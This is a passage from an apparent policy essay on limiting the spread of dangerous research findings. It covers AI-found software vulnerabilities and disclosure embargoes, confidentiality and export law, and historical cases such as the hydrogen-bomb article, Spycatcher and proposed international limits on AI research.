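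Researchers who redact a paper could use the same hashing technique, but if the secret is a short prompt, an outsider could guess thousands of possible prompts and check each one against the published hash. Adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it prevents this. A hash also can't show that a document is correct, so an independent check is still needed.

### More flaws than anyone could repair

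By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic was also using the model to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied totals from the company's website on 23 May. The table compares them with the totals Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

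| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day while maintainers were patching about three, and some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. The true number of unpatched flaws is probably somewhat lower, because Anthropic says it may miss patches that maintainers don't announce. Some of the 1,129 early reports that it sent unchecked, at the maintainers' request, may also have been mistaken.

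Even so, the usual 135-day deadline no longer works well. Every flaw reported by 22 May had passed it by early October, but Anthropic knew of only 629 patches in November, so at least 967 of those flaws had no known patch. Publishing all their details on schedule could expose users to attack. But if a company always waits for a patch, maintainers have less reason to hurry and users may never learn that they are at risk. A company could instead extend the deadline for maintainers who are working on a fix, and tell users how to protect themselves in the meantime.

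Waiting is also risky because other people may find the same flaws, as the security company VulnCheck pointed out. At the RAND report's annual rate of 5.7%, outsiders would find about 250 of the 4,458 flaws within a year. At the Harvard report's 15% to 20%, they would find roughly 670 to 890. Both rates predate AI models that can search for flaws, so the real number could be higher.

Companies with paid staff have coped better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Volunteer projects may have the same reports and the same amount of time, but nobody free to work on the fixes. For many open-source projects, paying people to check and repair code would probably help more than a longer embargo.

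Secrecy also hampered some defenders. At first, partners had asked for confidentiality agreements that limited what they could share. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic loosened these agreements in May so that partners could share findings with other organisations that needed them. An agreement meant to keep details from attackers should allow such sharing from the start.

Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the Harvard report, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). Outside evidence supports the claim that the model is unusually capable, because Mozilla's fixes are public and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model itself. Less outside evidence supports the total number of flaws. Security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of the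 6,202 flaws in open-source software that the model rated as serious. Of those checked, about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It still had no safeguards it considered strong enough for a general release.

### When an embargo fails

In 2017, Jann Horn of Google and several academic researchers found flaws in most modern computer processors that could expose passwords and other private data. The flaws became known as Meltdown and Spectre. Chip makers, software companies and large cloud providers agreed to keep them secret until 9 January 2018.

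The secret lasted about seven months. The main clue came from Linux, an operating system whose developers work in public. *14th January 2018* (Willison, 2018) quotes an observer who thought one change looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". On 2 January the news site The Register reported a serious processor flaw, and the companies disclosed it the next day.

Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explained that press reports and growing speculation had increased the risk of attacks. The company listed which of its products were already safe and what users of the others should do. It promised a full technical report, which it published later that day.

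The early release caught some defenders unprepared. All About Circuits reported that many people were still testing their patches because they had expected another week. The security company Digital Guardian took a more favourable view in *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*, noting that Microsoft already had fixes for 41 of 45 supported versions of Windows. Both accounts are plausible, since a large company that had known for months would have been readier than a small one.

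Other defenders had received no warning. Intel had told a few customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US authorities, according to press reports summarised in techyes' *Intel meltdown spectre no us goverment warning*. Several smaller cloud companies had to share information in an improvised chat group. The CERT Coordination Center, whose security advice many organisations follow, first said that complete protection required a new processor, then recommended installing updates instead. An earlier warning might have prevented that mistake.

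Once attackers are likely to know about a flaw, waiting until the original publication date mainly harms defenders outside the embargo. The participants should agree beforehand what will make them publish early, such as an accurate guess in the press or evidence of an attack. They should keep a draft notice ready, with instructions that people can follow without understanding the flaw. The full explanation can wait until more users are protected, unless defenders need it to build their own fixes.

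The participants also need a list of the organisations they decided not to tell, with a contact for each. If the embargo fails, the participants should immediately send those organisations the protective advice and any further details needed to act on it. Otherwise the organisations may first hear of the danger from a journalist.

Publishing an AI finding early makes sense only if readers can do something to protect themselves. Suppose a workshop guest posts the outline of a research team's method for misusing a chatbot, while the exact prompts remain private. The team should immediately tell the chatbot's developer, which can block the method and look for people using it. The team should keep withholding the prompts, though, because publishing them would give the public no extra protection.

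## What law and contracts can still restrain

Embargoes and access agreements depend on promises. Courts can often enforce a promise after part of a secret has been disclosed, but a person who promised nothing is usually free to repeat what they know.

### Who owes a duty of confidence

The table gives the usual position in the United States and Britain, though contracts vary.

| Who has the details | Usual source of a duty | What the team can do after a partial leak |
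|---|---|---|
| Employee | Employment contract, trade-secret law | Discipline or sue them, or ask a court to forbid further disclosure |
| Journal or conference reviewer | The venue's rules | Complain to the venue, which can bar the reviewer; a lawsuit is possible but uncertain |
| Researcher with approved access | A signed agreement | End their access, demand the return or deletion of files, sue for breach |
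| Workshop guest | None, unless the guest agreed to one | Ask them not to pass it on |
| Journalist with a leaked copy | Usually none | Ask for a delay or cuts |
| Independent discoverer | None | Offer to coordinate disclosure |

When one component of a finding leaks, people bound by a confidentiality agreement must normally still keep the others secret. Many of these agreements stop covering information once it becomes public through no fault of the person who signed. If an approved researcher has a team's method and prompts, and someone else posts the method online, the researcher may then discuss the method but must still keep the prompts secret. An agreement can make this clear by listing the components separately, and it can also forbid the researcher from confirming that a leaked version is accurate.

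Courts can enforce a duty to submit writing for review before publication, even when the writing reveals no secrets. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without the agency review his contract required. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court ordered Snepp to hand over his earnings from it. The threat of such a penalty may deter leaks, but imposing it doesn't make leaked information secret again.

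Trade-secret law can apply to some people who signed nothing, such as a company that buys a prompt knowing that an employee stole it. It doesn't prohibit anyone from reconstructing the prompt from a published paper or discovering it independently. American law protects information only if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. An AI company could probably show both for its model weights, but a university team might struggle to show that a dangerous prompt has this kind of value, since it is withholding the prompt for safety rather than profit.

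It is hard to bind people to secrecy once they have heard a finding. In English and American law, a promise generally binds someone only if they get something in return, and a talk they have already heard doesn't count. The team in the opening case could offer its sixty workshop guests a fuller briefing in exchange for signed promises of secrecy, but this would reveal more of the finding to them. It is usually better to send a polite email asking guests not to share what they heard.

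### What export rules count as published

Export controls apply even without a contract. The US Export Administration Regulations can require a licence to send certain technology or software abroad, or to share certain technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States. But they don't cover material that counts as published.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, in its text of August 2026, defines this as unclassified technology or software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It gives five examples:

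1. subscriptions that anyone can buy;
2. libraries and other collections open to the public;
3. unlimited distribution at a conference or other event that the interested public can generally attend;
4. unlimited distribution in any other form, including on a public website;
5. submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work that the sender intends to become public if it is accepted. The recipients can be co-authors, editors or reviewers in any country, researchers doing fundamental research, or organisers of open conferences.

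There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that are ready to use in a machine that makes guns.

Under the fifth example, a manuscript can count as published when only one editor has it. This approach dates back to at least 2010, when a question-and-answer supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations told researchers that they needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal for review. A neighbouring provision of the Code, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), also exempts fundamental research results that the researchers intend to publish.

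These rules therefore do little to contain a finding that its authors have already submitted or posted. The definition is also not limited to authorised releases, so details leaked to a public website may count as published.

Restricting a finding can bring part of it back under export rules. If authors agree to cut prompts from a paper and then send them to a foreign researcher who has promised not to share them, the prompts don't meet the regulations' definition of "published", because the authors no longer intend to publish them. The authors would need a licence only if another part of the regulations controls the material, the recipient or the intended use, which is probably not the case for most AI findings. The Commerce Department introduced controls on the weights of some very large models in January 2025, with an exemption for published weights, but announced in May 2025 that it would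 rescind them.

### The Dutch licence dispute

During the H5N1 dispute in early 2012, Dutch officials told Erasmus Medical Center that its researcher Ron Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, although the journal had received an earlier version months before. The centre applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April.

The centre then challenged the requirement in court. European Union export rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied, reasoning that the research had a practical aim and that the team had produced something new using known methods. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set this ruling aside because the centre had received the licence it asked for and so had no grounds to sue.

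The appeals court therefore left open whether European scientists need a licence to send a hazardous manuscript abroad. Such a requirement could stop details from reaching a foreign journal. It would do little about a preprint already online, because the public-domain exemption is likely to apply.

### Secret from the start

Most secrecy laws protect information that the government owns or has classified. The US Atomic Energy Act goes further by restricting all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some data on nuclear materials and energy, unless the government has declassified them. In March 1979 the media lawyer James Goodale explained the government's reading of the law in *‘Born Classified’*. Under this reading, the government need not show that it had ever classified the information, or that anyone had taken it from a government source. A private citizen who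 worked out a bomb design at home would hold restricted data from the moment of discovery.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government must decide each case individually. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can ask the patent office to impose a secrecy order, which lasts up to a year and is renewable. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent rights and go to prison. Inventors who comply can seek compensation. The standard order forbids disclosure to anyone who didn't already know of the invention, and it explicitly covers unpublished details, so it is designed for partial disclosure. It can't silence people who have already heard about the invention.

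In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device. He protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within about two months. Few AI capability findings would come under the Act, because researchers seldom try to patent ways of misusing AI systems.

No American law treats dangerous AI findings as secret from the start. Such a law would have to define the dangerous subject matter, which is much harder for AI than for atomic weapons. A rule restricting findings that help people break into computers, for example, would also restrict much of the research that helps defend those computers.

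### The hydrogen-bomb article

The government tested the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979 its managing editor sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work, and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that parts of it were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, arguing that the information was already public, and the government sued.

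In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, federal judge Robert Warren (1979) barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts of the article. He accepted that some of the information was public but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He thought it would not let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He gave weight to delaying other countries even if they would eventually succeed anyway. He also reasoned that a wrongful injunction would seriously infringe press freedom but a court could later correct it, whereas nobody could reverse a nuclear war.

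The magazine could soon argue more strongly that restriction came too late. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports containing the key concepts, and the reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. In June, in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion, Warren (1979) refused to lift the injunction. He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and he couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them. He also thought the recent press articles that touched on the concepts were too vague and speculative to reveal the secret.

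On 16 September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter in which the computer programmer Charles Hansen described the main concepts. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department dropped its efforts the next day, including a separate order against a student newspaper in Berkeley. The magazine printed Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

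The orders had restrained the magazine for about six months, but they did not bind Hansen or the Madison newspaper. Officials then turned to people who did owe a duty of secrecy. A press report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, described the Energy Department as more interested in finding scientists who might have helped the writers than in prosecuting the newspaper.

No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so other judges don't have to follow Warren's reasoning. It also remains unclear whether the government can restrain an article merely because it combines public facts in a dangerous way. The government argued that it could, but Warren found that Morland's article contained something new. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. The lack of a similar law for AI may therefore not rule out an emergency order against a researcher with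 a dangerous finding, though a government seeking one would have a much weaker case.

### Slides that the audience already had

In August 2008, three MIT students planned to give a talk at DEFCON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, on weaknesses in the fare system of Boston's transit authority, the MBTA. The organisers had already given attendees CDs containing the slides when the MBTA went to court. The day before the talk, Judge Douglas Woodlock temporarily barred the students from providing information that would materially help anyone attack the system. According to the Digital Media Law Project, he thought the talk would amount to transmitting a harmful program under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

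The MBTA had attached the slides and a report on the weaknesses to its complaint, which anyone could read online. The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported that this made most of the information about the flaws public. In their motion in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* (2008), the students argued that this disclosure undermined the MBTA's case, that the order violated their freedom of speech, and that the hacking law didn't cover communicating information about security.

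Judge George O'Toole first kept the order in place. Hanna (2008), in *Court tells students to disclose hacker secrets in T case*, reported that he also told the students to give him a paper they had written for a class and their correspondence with the organisers. Five days later he dissolved the order and, according to The Tech (2008), refused the MBTA's request for a five-month injunction. A lawyer for the students told Dark Reading (*Judge Lifts Gag Order On Student Subway Hackers*) that the judge had found the law unlikely to apply to an academic talk by security researchers.

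O'Toole decided the matter on the wording of the hacking law, so he did not have to settle whether the order was unconstitutional or how much the distributed slides mattered. The students won, but only after they had missed their talk, so even a ten-day order can stop a conference presentation.

To avoid the MBTA's mistake, anyone who asks a court to protect a hazardous detail should first ask permission to file it under seal, so that the public can't read it. The complaint can describe the danger in general terms.

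### The *Spycatcher* judgment

*Spycatcher* was the memoir of Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The British government was trying to stop its publication in Australia, where Wright lived. In June 1986 *The Observer* and *The Guardian* reported some of his allegations, and English courts barred both papers from publishing more until a full trial. The book came out in the United States in July 1987, and the British government didn't stop people from bringing copies home. Even so, on 30 July the House of Lords, then the highest British court, kept the ban by three votes to two. In October 1988 it refused to make the ban permanent.

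The newspapers complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in November 1991. It held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid all restraints before publication, but that they need very careful scrutiny because even a short delay can make news worthless. By 14 votes to 10, it accepted the ban up to 30 July 1987, because the newspapers might have published secret material before then and the ban preserved the government's right to a trial. It unanimously rejected the ban's continuation after that date because the book was no longer confidential. The government still wanted to deter other officers from writing memoirs, but the court did not consider that sufficient reason to silence newspapers.

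The worldwide release of the book ended the case for a ban on the press, but it did not excuse earlier breaches by those who owed a duty of confidence. The House of Lords said in 1988 that Wright had broken a lifelong duty of confidence. It also made *The Sunday Times* give up its profits from an extract printed two days before the American publication.

The European court didn't say how much disclosure destroys confidentiality, since a bestseller was an easy case. A preprint that was online for a week and downloaded 30 times would be much harder. Warren might have treated it like the library reports, which he still considered secret because nobody could show that an adversary had read them. The European court asked whether any confidentiality remained, and it might have decided that 30 unknown readers with copies were enough to end it. Authors who want to keep the rest of such a finding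 secret should record how long the preprint was online and how many people downloaded it.

### US policy on dangerous biology

American policy on dual-use biology works mainly through research funding. An executive order in May 2025 ended the 2024 policy and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement was released on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

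*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or evade detection, and that could seriously harm society. Research that might have such a result needs independent review before it can receive funding. The policy also bans federal funding for life-sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or people of concern elsewhere abroad. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions.

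Purely computational work is mostly outside the ban, even if it uses software to design new biological agents, unless it involves one of these entities of concern. The policy does apply when a proposal plans to make an agent that came from computational research. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology instead of prohibiting funding for research that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

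The policy's publication measures are largely suggestions. Journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing potentially dangerous work, and editors could scrutinise it more strictly than in ordinary peer review. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks them to identify such work. A project's risk plan can also include telling a publisher before submitting a manuscript. These measures help only if researchers recognise the danger before they post a preprint.

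The penalties are stronger. Institutions can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) adds that false certifications could expose them to claims for defrauding the government. But the funding penalties affect only institutions that receive federal money. The policy merely encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight, and it acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require legislation.

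An AI company without federal life-sciences funding could therefore find that its model designs more dangerous viruses, and publish the finding, without breaking this policy. A university team that relies on federal grants would have more reason for caution, but the policy wouldn't prohibit its purely computational work either. Like its predecessor, the policy doesn't cover fraud or network intrusion.

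### Proposed international limits on AI research

Some researchers want governments to restrict AI research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks until it is safe to do so. The agreement would limit the computing used to train models, require monitoring of large collections of AI chips, and prohibit research that brings such systems closer or makes violations harder to detect.

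*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including inspections, automated code reviews, rewards for whistleblowers, and auditors stationed inside AI companies. Another is pre-publication review of research that remains legal under monitoring at organisations that have declared themselves high-risk. Reviewers could stop a dangerous detail before it appeared in a preprint, which the screeners at preprint servers rarely have the time or expertise to do.

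Pre-publication review can't help once a result is public. Limits on chips could still make some published results harder to use, because anyone who knows a better training method also needs the computing power to run it at scale. Scher and colleagues expect published progress to make models trained within their proposed limits more capable by the time an agreement starts, and would let governments change the limits. Chip limits might work for a training method, but a published prompt that makes an existing model dangerous takes very little computing power to use.

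The proposals would restrict research that makes AI more powerful, but a capability finding often shows what an existing model can already do. An agreement could therefore ban a new training method and still let researchers publish a way to misuse an existing chatbot. Scher deliberately leaves open which research governments should restrict, so it is not yet clear how an agreement would treat such a paper.

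If an agreement did cover these findings, withheld details could stay secret for longer. Scher speculatively estimates that making frontier research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If reconstruction and rediscovery both fell to 10% of their earlier rates in the slow case of the secrecy model, expected secrecy with 12 holders would rise from about 17 months to five and a half years. Leaks would then account for two-thirds of the total risk, so adding many government reviewers could undo much of the gain.

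### Free expression and enforcement

Compulsory review before publication would face a serious constitutional challenge in the United States. Courts presume prior restraints invalid, and even Warren called for great scepticism towards them. A treaty would not avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court has treated constitutional rights as limits on treaties since *Reid v. Covert* in 1957. Governments could probably defend limits on large experiments more easily than limits on describing the results.

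The law is harder to predict for software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to needing an export licence to publish encryption code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. It therefore remains an open question whether officials can require a licence to publish dangerous AI code.

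Prepublication review is legally safer when researchers agree to it. A company could make it a condition of employment, as the CIA did with Snepp, or a funder could attach it to a grant. Researchers could also submit papers voluntarily. In 1981 an American study group recommended that cryptographers send papers to the National Security Agency before publishing them. Some did, but those who disliked the arrangement could ignore it.

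Critics also worry that officials would suppress embarrassing or inconvenient research. An AI company might welcome a rule that kept outsiders from publishing its model's faults. The National Academies proceedings describe a Cold War committee that weighed the risk of helping Soviet missile builders and still preferred to seek security through open scientific achievement rather than secrecy. A review body could reduce the risk of abuse by giving written reasons, meeting short deadlines and letting authors appeal to a court, but the court would also need to see the hazardous details.

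Enforcement would be easiest at large AI companies, because governments know where they are and frontier training needs many chips. It would be much harder elsewhere. Scher cites an estimate that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip, to develop about half of the new techniques in two well-known models. The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so someone could test many forbidden ideas without exceeding the chip limit.

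Monitoring public research could identify people who openly break the rules, as Scher points out, but by then their results would be public. A government could punish them, though this might convince readers that the results were worth copying. People who work alone and publish nothing would be harder to find, especially if AI systems do most of the research.
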